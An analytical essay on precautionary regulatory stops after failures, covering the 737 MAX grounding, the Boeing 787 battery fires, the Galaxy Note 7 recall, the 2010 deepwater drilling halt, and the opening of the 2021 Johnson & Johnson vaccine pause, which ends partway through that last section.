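Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff on Sunday 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the MAX within a day and Europe followed on 12 March, though nobody yet had the flight recorder data. On 11 March the FAA told foreign regulators that outside reports were likening the crash to the Lion Air crash, but that it had no data from which to draw conclusions. On the evening of 12 March the FAA announced that its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

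In 2023 the inspector general reported that engineers at the agency's Seattle office, which oversaw Boeing, had recommended a grounding because the two accidents looked similar. Wallace reported for CNN that conflicting data suggested different systems were responsible. Senior officials chose to wait for more detailed information.

On the morning of 13 March, in what Bahrami described as an urgent call, Boeing told him that it had compared the tracks of the Ethiopian and Lion Air flights and that their movements matched. Searchers had also found part of the wing-flap mechanism in the retracted position, and MCAS operates only when the flaps are up. Bahrami told the acting administrator, Dan Elwell, that they needed to ground the fleet. The FAA did so at three o'clock that afternoon, using an emergency order of prohibition instead of an airworthiness directive. The House Transportation Committee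 (2020) noted in its preliminary findings that China, the European Union and Canada had acted first.

The FAA's best argument for waiting is that an apparent similarity can point to the wrong feature, as the aircraft model did in the DC-10 grounding of 1979. Two aircraft that crash soon after takeoff might have had different faults, or one might have had none. A regulator that grounds a fleet before it has evidence of what links the accidents may also not know what to repair or when to let the aircraft fly again. The FAA's evidence pointed to MCAS, so its order started with a specific defect for Boeing to correct. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* presents the delay as time spent obtaining and interpreting better data.

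The December estimate gave officials who believed it a further reason to doubt the link. It implied only about a 1% chance of a second MCAS crash between late October and early March. If the MAX otherwise met EASA's safety target for large aircraft, the chance of an unrelated technical crash in the same period was about 3%.

But the second crash was also evidence about the estimate. If one crew in ten failed to respond properly, the chance of another MCAS crash rose to about 11%, and MCAS became the likelier explanation. Those who wanted to act on the similarity between the crashes did not have to prove that MCAS had caused the second. They already knew that every MAX had a dangerous defect and that the only protection was an untested assumption about pilots. A substantial chance that this assumption had just failed justified a stop while investigators compared the flight tracks. If the tracks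 had differed, regulators could have reconsidered within days.

The case for grounding the aircraft immediately was stronger after the second crash. The engineer's estimate of a 25% chance in 60 days implies a chance of about 1.4% over the three days that the FAA waited, although the true figure was lower because other countries were already parking their aircraft. No third aircraft crashed. Only 74 of the 387 aircraft belonged to US airlines, so the delay allowed just three more days of flights by a small domestic fleet, at a risk comparable to the one the FAA had accepted for seven months of worldwide flying. Waiting for evidence had value, but the FAA could have grounded the aircraft while it waited.

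Since the 2023 review, the FAA has agreed to document how it makes such decisions. According to HSToday, the inspector general's seven recommendations included this and a review of whether TARAM's numerical guidelines still meet the agency's needs.

### The return to service

The grounding lasted 20 months, until 18 November 2020. To end it, the FAA (2020) replaced its November 2018 directive with one that set conditions for each aircraft. Operators had to install new flight-control and display software, revise the flight manual again, reroute the wiring that controls the stabiliser and test the angle-of-attack sensors. Each aircraft then had to complete a test flight without passengers. Separately, the FAA had to approve each US airline's revised pilot training, and airlines had to do maintenance on aircraft parked for more than a year.

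A change to MCAS alone would have dealt with the failure mechanism behind both crashes. The conditions for lifting the grounding expanded because regulators examined more of the aircraft and found other problems. Wire bundles ran too close together in about a dozen places, and a short circuit there could, in a remote case, leave pilots unable to control the stabiliser. The FAA refused Boeing's request to leave the bundles as they were. In January 2020 the two flight-control computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly with the new software, and in April Boeing announced two more software faults to correct. One could have caused a runaway stabiliser independently of MCAS.

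It would have been hard to release the fleet with those faults known, even though they had caused neither crash. But keeping it grounded meant that airlines and Boeing could not predict from the original defect when the grounding would end. Boeing stopped production in January 2020 and restarted it in May. By then it had about 400 finished aircraft it could not deliver.

The FAA also carried out the compliance checks on the design changes itself, instead of delegating them to Boeing as it often had before. But the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure during recertification. In 2023 the inspector general found that the FAA still lacked measured data on how pilots respond to unusual situations. In a 2026 review of a MAX engine feature, accident investigators similarly said that the FAA's risk assessment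 relied too heavily on human judgement and "may not be conservative enough", according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*.

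## Battery fires in the Boeing 787 and the Galaxy Note 7

In 2013 the FAA let the grounded Boeing 787 fly again before investigators knew why its batteries had failed, whereas the 737 MAX returned to service after engineers had identified and corrected the fault behind both crashes. Investigators never found the cause of the 787 failures, but the modified design worked as intended when a battery cell failed again. In 2016 Samsung thought it knew why its Galaxy Note 7 phones were catching fire. It replaced the batteries it blamed with another supplier's, but some of the replacement phones also caught fire.

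### Two battery failures in nine days

On 7 January 2013, after the passengers and crew had left a Japan Airlines 787 at a gate in Boston, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin. A mechanic found flames at the battery that starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that generates electricity. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the airline had received the aircraft 18 days earlier and flown it only 169 hours, so wear was an unlikely explanation. Four days after the fire, the FAA announced a review of the 787's critical systems but let the fleet keep flying.

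On 16 January, an All Nippon Airways 787 was climbing through 32,000 feet over Japan when the crew received a battery warning and smelled burning. They landed at Takamatsu 20 minutes later and evacuated the aircraft. Four of the 137 people on board suffered minor injuries, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014). This time the failed battery was the main one, which supplies backup power in flight. Boeing used the same model of battery in both positions, so the FAA could easily see what the two failures had in common.

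The two Japanese airlines stopped flying their 787s that day, and the FAA followed with emergency directive 2013-02-51. It covered every 787, although only six were on the US register, and regulators elsewhere issued similar orders. Like the MD-11 order of 2025, it required work that nobody had yet designed. Operators had to modify the battery system, "or take other actions", using a method approved by an FAA office in Seattle. The FAA wrote that the cause was still under investigation and called the order interim action. The directive did not require anyone to find the cause before flights resumed, and neither did an FAA statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *FAA regulators ground all Boeing 787 Dreamliners* (2013), which said operators had to demonstrate that the batteries were safe.

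The FAA could already see that Boeing's estimate of the risk was wrong. Boeing had predicted that a battery cell would vent (burst its safety valve and release hot gas) about once in 10 million flight hours, but this happened twice in the fleet's first 52,000. The observed rate was nearly 400 times the predicted one. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two such failures so early would have been about 1 in 74,000.

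The prediction was based on about 14,000 industrial cells made by the same manufacturer, GS Yuasa, which knew of no failures among them. In such cases, engineers calculate the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with seeing no failures. That rate depends on the confidence level they choose. GS Yuasa used 60%, and the Japan Transport Safety Board thought it should have used 90% or 95%. Even 95% would have raised the estimate only about threefold. The assumption that industrial cells were comparable to aircraft cells probably mattered more. The two kinds had different chemistry, and the NTSB found no documented analysis comparing their operating conditions.

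The case for a grounding also depended on how often a battery failure would destroy an aircraft, which nobody knew. At one battery failure per 26,000 hours, the risk would exceed EASA's grounding threshold of one catastrophe in 500,000 hours if more than about 1 in 20 failures brought an aircraft down. After one fire on the ground and one emergency landing, the FAA had no good basis for ruling out a rate that high.

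### How one cell destroyed a battery

Each battery holds eight lithium-ion cells in a metal case. Each cell contains long sheets of electrode wound into a roll, with a thin plastic separator between them. If the electrodes touch, the internal short circuit heats the cell. Above a certain temperature, chemical reactions in the cell produce heat faster than it can escape, a process called thermal runaway. The cell swells and vents, and its heat can push neighbouring cells into runaway as well. In Boston, all eight cells went into runaway.

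Boeing had considered internal short circuits before the 787 entered service but assumed that only the affected cell would vent, without a fire. It relied heavily on a single test in 2006, when GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of a prototype battery and none of the other cells vented. Unlike the batteries on the aircraft, the prototype had no ground wire on its case.

Japanese investigators later ran three nail tests to see whether grounding the battery case mattered. In the two tests with a ground wire, the failure spread to other cells. The damaged cell swelled until it touched a metal bar, which let a large current flow through the case to ground, and electrical arcs added more heat. In the test without the wire, the failure stayed in one cell. But in an NTSB test that began at 70°C, the battery's maximum operating temperature, a battery without the wire still failed completely.

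These tests showed how the failure developed after a cell short-circuited, but nobody knew why the cell had short-circuited.

### A repair for an unknown cause

The FAA approved Boeing's plan for a new battery system on 12 March 2013 and replaced the January order on 22 April. In the new directive, the FAA (2013) acknowledged that neither the American nor the Japanese investigators had determined the cause. Boeing and the FAA had reviewed all the potential causes they could identify and designed three layers of protection.

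Some changes were meant to make a cell less likely to fail. Boeing wrapped each cell in electrical insulation, fitted locking nuts so that loose terminals would not overheat, and improved the drainage in case condensation was causing short circuits. It also narrowed the battery's operating voltage range and tightened factory testing. Each measure addressed a possible cause and would help only if that cause was real.

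Other changes were meant to stop a failing cell from setting off its neighbours. Boeing added insulation between the cells, put heat-resistant sleeves on the wiring and made openings in the battery case to let hot gas out. It also isolated the battery electrically from the new enclosure around it, which should remove the path to ground that fed the arcs in the Japanese tests.

The 787's battery was enclosed in a sealed stainless steel box in case every other safeguard failed. A titanium duct connects the box to the outside of the aircraft. If the battery overheats, the pressure bursts a thin metal disc and the gas escapes through the duct instead of into the aircraft. This works whether the fire began with a stray metal particle or a damaged separator.

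The original certification conditions had not required this much protection. But the NTSB quotes an industry guideline, already in use when Boeing developed the 787, that recommends much the same approach. Under the guideline, where a wrong assumption could seriously reduce safety, designers can show that the system "limits or bounds the achievable consequences of an assumption error". In 2006, Boeing assumed that a failure would stay in one cell. The new installation was designed to keep the aircraft safe even if a failure spread to other cells.

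The FAA estimated the cost of the modification at $464,678 per aircraft, mostly for parts. It skipped public comment, as it had in January, but this time mainly because a delay would have kept aircraft on the ground after a repair was available. AIN's *Boeing 787 Closes In On Service Re-entry* (2013) reports that the FAA also kept the 787's permission to fly routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport. That required considerable trust in the new installation, since a crew over the Pacific might have to fly for three hours after a battery failed.

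Ethiopian Airlines resumed 787 flights on 27 April, according to AIN (2014), a little over three months after the order. As extra precautions, Japanese airlines made a test flight after the modification, monitored the batteries in flight and inspected a random sample of those in use. These checks could reveal problems the changes had missed, which was useful when nobody knew what had gone wrong.

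### What the investigators could not establish

The Japanese investigators published their final report in September 2014, and the NTSB adopted its own in November. The NTSB concluded that an internal short circuit had started the Boston fire, and the Japanese investigators thought one had probably caused the Takamatsu failure. In both cases the heat had destroyed much of the evidence.

The Japan Transport Safety Board was left with three possible causes: metal particles inside a cell, a damaged separator, and deposits of lithium metal that can form when a cold battery charges. It noted that the failures had all happened in January, which suggested the deposits, but it thought deposits alone were unlikely to have caused them.

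The NTSB found manufacturing practices at GS Yuasa's factory that could cause defects in the cells. Workers flattened the rolled electrodes by hand, which could leave wrinkles, and welded parts near open cells, which could let in debris. GS Yuasa scanned the finished cells, but not in enough detail to show small wrinkles or debris. The company told the Japanese investigators that its clean rooms and inspections made contamination unlikely.

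In another test, the NTSB repeatedly drew the heavy current needed to start the auxiliary power unit, and a connection in one cell reached 157°C, hot enough to damage the separator. This might explain the Boston failure, but the main battery that failed at Takamatsu delivers only about a sixth of that current, so the two failures may not have had the same root cause. If the FAA had waited for the root cause of the Boston failure and corrected only that, it could have left the Takamatsu problem in place.

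The NTSB still named a probable cause. It blamed the short circuit, Boeing's failure to design for its worst effects, and the FAA's failure to notice that omission during certification. Only the short circuit remained unexplained, and the enclosure directly addressed the design failure. The chairman of the Japanese board, Norihiro Goto, told reporters, "Maybe we have not found the cause but we have a workable solution," according to the aviation journalist Negroni.

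The DC-10 returned to service in 1979 after investigators traced its crash to maintenance damage. Requiring investigators to find the cause of the 787's battery failures before it flew again could have kept it grounded indefinitely. Twenty-two months after the grounding order, two national investigations had ended without identifying the cause, and much of the physical evidence had burned.

### The cell failure at Narita

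On 14 January 2014, a mechanic preparing a Japan Airlines 787 for departure from Narita saw smoke coming out of the aircraft. One of the main battery's eight cells had vented. The other seven still showed normal voltage, there had been no arcing, and the gas had left through the duct. The enclosure had kept the cells' flammable liquid electrolyte out of the cabin.

The measures to prevent cell failures had therefore failed at least once. With only three failures in total, it is also hard to tell whether the measures made them rarer. The fleet had two failures in its first 52,000 hours and only one in roughly 200,000 hours after the modification, but even if the rate had never changed, there was about a one in ten chance that at least two of the three would fall in the early period. Even the later rate is some 50 times what Boeing originally predicted.

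The evidence for containment is better, although Narita was a mild test because only one cell failed and the enclosure never had to hold a whole burning battery. For a whole-battery fire, the FAA relied on Boeing's analysis and on Boeing tests that FAA specialists had watched. If the only condition for lifting the grounding had been eliminating the causes of cell failure, Narita would have shown that the FAA lifted it too early. As it was, the failure damaged a battery but did not endanger the aircraft.

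### The Galaxy Note 7 and the wrong assumption

Galaxy Note 7 phones began catching fire within weeks of their release in August 2016. Samsung attributed the fires to one supplier's batteries and decided to use another supplier's in the replacements. On 15 September, Samsung and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) recalled about 1 million phones in the United States and told owners to switch them off immediately. The CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* (2016) lists 92 reports of overheating batteries and gives owners the choice of a refund, another device or a new Note 7 "with a different battery".

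For customers who chose a new Note 7, a different battery was in effect the condition for using the phone again. This assumed that the first supplier's batteries caused the danger and that replacing them would remove it. Lee (2016), in *Samsung Note 7 recall in US expands to replacement phones*, describes the replacements as a "presumed safe alternative". Within a month, replacement phones had also caught fire, and Samsung stopped producing, selling and exchanging the Note 7 on 10 October.

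Three days later the recall grew to cover every Note 7 sold or exchanged in the United States. The CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* (2016) gives the total as about 1.9 million, including the million phones already recalled. This time owners could choose a refund or a different Samsung phone, but not another Note 7. PropertyCasualty360 (2016) reports that Samsung ended production permanently and cut its third-quarter operating profit by $2.3 billion. Samsung did not yet know why the replacements were failing, but it did not need to know the cause to withdraw the whole model.

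Samsung announced its explanation in January 2017. About 700 of its engineers had reproduced the fires in tests of more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 separate batteries, and had found two unrelated defects. In the original batteries, the pouch left too little room at one corner and bent the negative electrode, which could bring the electrodes into contact. In the replacements, sharp ridges left by welding could pierce the separator, and some batteries also lacked a piece of insulating tape.

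Samsung had been partly right in September, because the original batteries were defective. But it wrongly inferred that a different supplier's batteries would be safe. A defect in one product is very weak evidence about whether its substitute has a defect of its own. Samsung also took responsibility for failing to identify the problems before the phone went on sale. If weak testing was the root cause, it affected both batteries, and changing supplier could not fix it.

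A small test would probably not have revealed this before Samsung sent out the replacements. The 92 reports among a million phones are roughly one failure per 11,000 phones over the first few weeks. Testing 1,000 replacements with the same failure rate for a similar period would have produced no failures about nine times out of ten. To be 95% confident that the replacements were any safer than the originals, Samsung would have needed to test around 33,000 without a failure. At the same rate, a test of 200,000 phones should produce about 18 failures, enough for engineers to compare and look for a pattern.

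These numbers are rough, since not every report is a confirmed battery failure and a laboratory can stress a battery harder than a user. But they show why a short trial of the replacements would have been weak evidence that they were safe. Samsung could have offered only refunds and other models while it tested tens of thousands of phones. The lost sales would have cost it far less than recalling the phone a second time and discontinuing it.

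Boeing could enclose the 787's battery in a steel box and vent it outside the aircraft, but Samsung had no room for such protection in a phone that people keep in a pocket or beside a bed. If the effects of a failure cannot be contained, an order can end safely only when there is good evidence that the failure will not recur. Without that evidence, the manufacturer has to withdraw the product, as Samsung eventually did.

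### Effects outside the enclosure

A regulator that relies on containment does not need to know the cause of a failure, but it does need to know all the effects the failure can have. Boeing's original safety case for the 787 also relied on limiting the effects, but it misjudged them. It assumed that one cell would vent without fire and that the ventilation system would deal with the smoke. At Takamatsu the failure spread through the battery, and some of the expelled smoke probably came back in through the cabin air intake. Boeing had based its claim about effects on an unrealistic test, and that claim was as unreliable as Samsung's claim about a cause.

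The new steel enclosure dealt with fire, heat, pressure, smoke and leaking electrolyte, but it could not restore power if the battery cut out. When the Japanese investigators made a cell vent in their tests, a safety switch meant to disconnect an overcharged battery sometimes opened even though the battery was not overcharged, and the battery's output dropped to zero at once. Boeing saw the same thing in a test of its own.

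The 787 can usually tolerate losing its main battery because its engines drive four generators and its auxiliary power unit drives two more. The loss would be grave if those generators had also failed and the crew needed the battery as a last resort. More than a year after the aircraft had returned to service, the Japan Transport Safety Board considered that combination very unlikely but asked the FAA to assess it. It also recommended that Boeing correct the switch. The FAA's decision to let the aircraft fly in the meantime is defensible because the generators provided protection that did not depend on the battery, but it would have been better to find this effect before approving the modification.

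The enclosure also gave no protection from fires in the aircraft's other batteries. In July 2013, less than three months after the 787 returned to service, the FAA ordered operators to remove or inspect its emergency locator transmitter, a radio beacon that helps rescuers find a crashed aircraft. The order followed a beacon fire on an Ethiopian Airlines 787 parked in London. AeroInside's *ANA B788 near Takamatsu on Jan 16th 2013, battery problem* attributes that fire to thermal runaway in the beacon's lithium battery, which had a different chemistry from the batteries that had led to the grounding. The hot gas and flames reached the aircraft's structure directly.

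The January order had covered one model of battery, and the repair for that model was still sound. An order covering every lithium battery on the aircraft might have led someone to examine the beacon earlier, but it would also have required a separate analysis of each device and probably a longer grounding. The FAA could end the 787's grounding after three months partly because the order concerned two identical batteries in known places, and engineers could test most of their possible effects on the aircraft.

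## The 2010 halt to deepwater drilling

In May 2010 the US government stopped 33 deepwater drilling rigs because of an accident on another rig. Unlike the grounded 787s, which came from one manufacturer and had identical batteries, the rigs were run by many different companies. A federal judge blocked the order within a month, finding that the government had not explained why one rig's failure meant the others were dangerous. The government then wrote a better explanation and stopped essentially the same kind of drilling again.

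The Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP leased from the contractor Transocean, had just finished an exploratory well in the Gulf of Mexico when it exploded on 20 April 2010. Eleven workers died, the rig sank two days later, and oil flowed from the well, called Macondo, until mid-July. The last defence against such an uncontrolled release of oil and gas is the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and hydraulic rams on top of the well. Some of the rams are blades that should cut the drill pipe and seal the hole. The Deepwater Horizon's preventer, under almost 5,000 feet of water, failed to stop the flow. In July it was still on the seabed, where investigators could not take it apart.

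### Rigs that passed inspection

Six days after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar sent every Gulf inspector from the Minerals Management Service, his department's offshore regulator, to the deepwater rigs. The agency's *MMS Deepwater Drilling Rig Inspection Report* (2010) covers 29 rigs and lists violations on two. On one, the crew had been testing the blowout preventer from only one of its two control stations. The other had flammable scrap in a welding area, an uncovered hole and expired eyewash bottles.

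These results gave Salazar little assurance that the other rigs were safe, because the Deepwater Horizon had passed its own most recent inspections. It was last cited for a safety violation in 2007, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil rig missed inspections, records show* (2010), although inspectors had also missed some of the required monthly visits. The rig inspectors could only check compliance with existing rules, and nobody knew whether those rules covered whatever had gone wrong. By contrast, the mechanics who examined UPS's grounded MD-11s in 2025 knew which part to inspect.

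The Department of the Interior had stopped processing drilling permits during a 30-day safety review. That review ended on 27 May with the department's *Increased Safety Measures for Energy Development on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), which made 22 technical recommendations. Its executive summary added a six-month halt to drilling from floating rigs. A notice to companies on 30 May applied the halt to new wells in more than 500 feet of water. Existing wells could keep producing oil, and BP could keep drilling the relief wells meant to stop the leak.

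The federal law on offshore drilling let Interior suspend any activity that threatened "serious, irreparable, or immediate harm", or suspend work while companies installed safety equipment. Unlike the FAA's test for an airworthiness directive, it did not require a separate finding that the same danger was likely to exist elsewhere. Salazar could therefore issue the order without his department writing down what the 33 rigs had in common with the one that sank.

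### Hornbeck v. Salazar

Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply vessels for offshore rigs, sued on 7 June, and other vessel and shipyard companies joined it. They asked for a preliminary injunction to block the halt until a full trial. To get one, they had to show that they would probably win, that they faced harm that later payment could not properly repair, that this harm outweighed any harm to the government, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana ruled for them on 22 June in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010).

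Feldman could not replace Interior's judgement with his own. A court may overturn an agency's decision only if it is unlawful, "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the review is meant to be narrow. But the agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. Feldman therefore had to judge how well Interior had explained its decision, and he did not have to decide whether deepwater drilling was safe.

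The judge found that the safety report dealt with BP and the Deepwater Horizon and did not analyze the danger from the other rigs. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, the environmental lawyer David Guest answered that after a 747 crash it would be reasonable to ground the fleet until investigators found the cause. Both comparisons leave out the shared feature that justifies a grounding. A regulator grounds 747s after one crashes because they have a common design, and it leaves other models flying. The 33 rigs did not share an overall design, though they might well have shared the part that failed.

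There was some evidence that cutting rams could fail. In one study that Interior gave the court, the rams on three of six rigs failed to shear their pipe samples at a set pressure. In a later study, rams failed to shear 7.5% of 214 samples. Judge Feldman could not see how this showed that the equipment was unreliable at 500 feet, and asked whether it was rational to call all equipment flawed because some was. I would put more weight on those tests than he did, because the rams are a last defence, and if they sometimes fail in tests, they are suspect on every rig that relies on them.

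But Interior had handed over the studies without saying what they implied for the 33 rigs, and a court reviewing an agency's reasoning is not supposed to supply the missing argument.

The depth limit had a similar problem. The safety report discussed the difficulty of drilling below 1,000 feet, but the notice to companies set the limit at 500. Interior had a sensible reason for the lower figure, since beyond about 500 feet companies have to use floating rigs instead of jack-up rigs, which stand on the seabed. That reason appeared in documents for the lawsuit but not in the report. Feldman also faulted Interior for ignoring the obvious alternative of suspending each rig only until it met the new safety requirements.

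The executive summary recommended the halt and then immediately stated that seven experts identified by the National Academy of Engineering had peer-reviewed the report's recommendations. Those experts had reviewed the technical recommendations but not the halt. Eight of the outside reviewers, including five from the academy's group, publicly opposed a blanket stop. Feldman called the summary's statement misleading and said it might raise doubts about the integrity of the whole process.

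Interior had already apologised to the reviewers on 3 June. In November the Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General's *Federal Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010) traced the false implication to an edit by White House staff, who returned the text at two or three in the morning. Officials said they had not meant to mislead anyone, and three reviewers told the inspectors they accepted this. But two of the three still objected that Interior had asked experts to review its technical recommendations and not the far larger decision to stop drilling. Government lawyers argued that the disagreement was legally irrelevant because the decision belonged to the secretary. He was free to overrule his advisers, but the summary implied that they agreed with him.

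As evidence of harm, the companies cited cancelled contracts and rigs that might leave for other parts of the world. The government responded by citing a filing Hornbeck had made to investors three days before it sued. Hornbeck had told them that the halt did not entitle customers to cancel its nine long-term charters in Gulf deepwater drilling, and that it was "reasonably optimistic" about finding other work. Feldman nonetheless accepted that the losses were real and would spread through the region.

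### The risk of a second spill

The Department of the Interior's legal brief, *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2010), made a stronger case than the safety report had. It argued that an agency acting temporarily in an emergency need not wait for investigators to finish, and that clean inspections under the old rules could not show whether those rules were adequate. It also warned that a second blowout could overwhelm the response to the first. Feldman mentioned this last concern but barely analysed it. In a footnote he called it "disturbing" that the spill was taking up so much of Interior's resources.

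On 8 July an appeals court declined to suspend his injunction, because Interior had not shown that drilling was likely to resume in the meantime. Four days later Salazar withdrew the May order and issued a new one, running to 30 November. The Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010) gives three separate grounds and treats each as sufficient by itself:

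| Ground for the halt | What linked the other rigs to the accident | What had changed by October |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling safety | Blowout preventers from a few manufacturers, with standardised parts | New rules on well design, drilling fluids and preventer testing |
| Containment | No company had a proven way to cap a deepwater blowout | BP's new equipment was available to others, and large oil companies had pledged $1 billion for a containment system |
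| Spill response | Companies' plans relied on the same ships, equipment and crews | Macondo was sealed, and far fewer ships and crews were tied up there |

The new order defined its scope by equipment instead of water depth. It covered wells with a blowout preventer either on the seabed or at the surface on a floating facility. Salazar acknowledged that this had the same practical effect as the 500-foot cutoff, so the change mainly clarified the reason for the cutoff.

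He now had evidence from outside the Deepwater Horizon for the drilling-safety ground, because tougher tests had revealed unexpected problems with the blowout preventers on BP's relief wells. Few companies made preventers, so he thought it unlikely that only BP's had such faults, though this was an inference. He also argued that not knowing the root cause was a danger in itself, since other operators might be doing whatever had caused the blowout. Taken alone, that argument would also justify stopping shallow-water rigs, or any other activity with an unexplained accident in its past. It was limited to a particular set of rigs because those rigs used common equipment.

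The spill-response reason for the halt did not depend on what had caused the blowout. Even if the other rigs were as safe in July as they had been in March, another blowout would have done more damage because the response ships were already in use. There were too few ships even for one spill. BP had projected that it could skim more than 491,000 barrels a day, but by early July it was averaging fewer than 900. The Coast Guard and the Environmental Protection Agency had relaxed their rules so that vessels reserved for other regions could join the work. At a meeting in late June, industry representatives could not assure Interior that anyone had the resources for a second spill.

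### Stopping firms that have not failed

Feldman called the May order "punitive", and it must have felt that way to a company with a clean record. But precautionary orders do not require fault, and airlines that had maintained their MD-11s well still had to ground them in 2025. A firm that has not failed can fairly demand a reason for the order that applies to it.

The best argument for halting other companies' drilling concerned spill response. Regulations already required every operator to show that it could respond to a worst-case spill from its own well. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told Congress that companies' response plans looked alike because they relied on the same resources. Once those resources had gone to BP's Macondo well, even a company with flawless equipment could no longer be confident of meeting that condition of its permission to drill. This argument did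 not accuse the company of anything, but the company still had to stop drilling because of a shortage that BP's well had created.

The July order's lack of an early release provision was harder to defend. Salazar considered letting operators resume once they met defined criteria, but rejected the idea because too many questions about safety, containment and response remained open. He also turned down industry proposals to exempt lower-risk work, such as wells into known reservoirs. An airline with PW4000 engines could fly again as soon as its fan blades passed inspection, but a drilling company could not resume work early by retesting its blowout preventer.

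An industry-wide order needs a reason, based on the failure, for covering each class of operator. Those reasons also indicate which operators could be exempted. A well drilled into a known reservoir may be less likely to blow out, which weakens the drilling-safety reason for including it, but a blowout there would still require spill-response ships. An operator that could bring its own ships would resolve the spill-response concern but not the doubts about its blowout preventer. In May, the Interior Department had not made any of these distinctions. By July, it had connected the broad class of floating rigs to the accident, but it postponed deciding about the smaller classes within it.

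### How the halt ended

Salazar lifted the suspension on 12 October, seven weeks early. In the Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010), he found enough progress on all three grounds. Investigators were still working, and he referred only to the "suspected root causes" of the accident. In place of the halt, each operator's chief executive had to certify that the company complied with the new rules, and the company had to show binding commitments that containment equipment would be available promptly. Inspectors also planned to check each operation before drilling resumed. By October Interior knew what to require of operators, and its new approach was close to the individual one that Feldman had faulted it for not considering in June.

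The legal dispute continued after the halt ended. In February 2011 the district court held Interior in contempt for imposing the July order after the injunction, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011). An appeals court reversed that finding 2–1 in April 2013, as Winston & Strawn's *Hornbeck Offshore Services Decision* (2013) reports. The contempt case concerned whether Interior had defied the injunction, not whether its new reasoning was sound. In *Interior Hits the Pause Button Again*, the legal scholar Holly Doremus (2010) thought the courts were wrong about the May order and that the July one should survive in any case.

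A presidential commission reported on the accident in January 2011. According to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, the commission traced the immediate causes to identifiable mistakes by BP, Transocean and Halliburton, the contractor that cemented the well. Mother Jones' *BP Disaster was "Avoidable"* (2011) notes that seven of the nine critical decisions on the commission's list saved time. The commissioners called the root causes "systemic" rather than the fault of a few rogue companies, and thought such a blowout might well happen again without major reform.

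Feldman distrusted the kind of inference that extends a verdict on three companies to a whole industry. It is more plausible here because two of the three were contractors. Nine rigs on the regulator's inspection list from the spring were Transocean's, and they were working for BP and six other oil companies. An order against BP alone would have left most of those rigs drilling.

### What the halt cost

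In court, each side measured the halt's effect in the way that helped its case. The government said that the halt affected less than 1% of the Gulf's oil and gas structures, most of which were existing production facilities. But about a third of the rigs then drilling or servicing wells in the Gulf were in deep water, which is a better measure of the disruption to companies like Hornbeck. The judge cited an estimated 150,000 jobs directly related to offshore operations, but that figure includes people whose work continued.

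Mason (2010), in *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium on Offshore Oil and Gas Exploration*, estimated losses of $2.1 billion and 8,169 jobs in the Gulf states, or $2.8 billion and 12,046 jobs nationwide. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, published the study. Mason used a model that estimates how lost output in one industry affects its suppliers and the shops where its workers spend their wages. He assumed that production would stop for six months, which the order did not require. His estimate also cannot cover a halt to all Gulf production, because six months of Gulf oil would have been worth more than $15 billion even at $50 a barrel. His total is a rough guide at best. Companies also found other work for some of their idle capacity, including five Hornbeck vessels that had joined the cleanup.

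Salazar wrote that another disaster would cost more than the halt, which is very likely true, but the comparison leaves out how probable another disaster was. Deepwater drilling had begun in earnest in the late 1990s, and one such accident in about twelve years suggests a roughly 4% chance in any six months. At that rate, paying $2.1 billion to avoid six months of risk makes sense only if a second spill would cost about $50 billion or more. One accident is a very poor basis for estimating a rate, and the true figure could be several times higher or lower. The halt also postponed more wells than it cancelled, so much of its value depended on companies drilling them more safely later, or at least when ships were available to respond to a spill.

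## The 2021 pause of a Covid vaccine, and how to weigh a stop against its cost

A halt to vaccination during a pandemic is harder to make up for than a halt to drilling, which leaves the oil in the ground, because some people catch the disease while they wait. On 13 April 2021, when the United States was recording about 70,000 new Covid cases a day, two federal agencies recommended that clinics stop giving Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. They lifted the pause ten days later.

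The agencies were the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. In *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, Schuchat and Marks (2021) reported six cases of a rare clotting disorder among more than 6.8 million doses. All six were women aged 18 to 48 who fell ill 6 to 13 days after the injection. They had both clots in the veins that drain the brain and a shortage of platelets, which help blood to clot. Doctors usually treat clots with heparin, but it could be dangerous for these patients.

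Six cases were stronger evidence than they would have been for an ordinary disorder, and European regulators were already worried about a similar problem with AstraZeneca's vaccine. Peter Marks of the FDA called the cases "very, very similar" (Zimmer, Weiland and LaFraniere, 2021). Both vaccines use an adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds, to carry a coronavirus gene into the body. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines use mRNA instead, and officials had seen no such clots after more than 180 million doses. The adenovirus was therefore a plausible cause, and the agencies could keep most of the country's vaccine supply in use.

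The pause was advice, not a ban, since the vaccine kept its emergency authorisation. The pause would last until the CDC's advisory committee and the FDA had reviewed the cases.

### What the ten days bought

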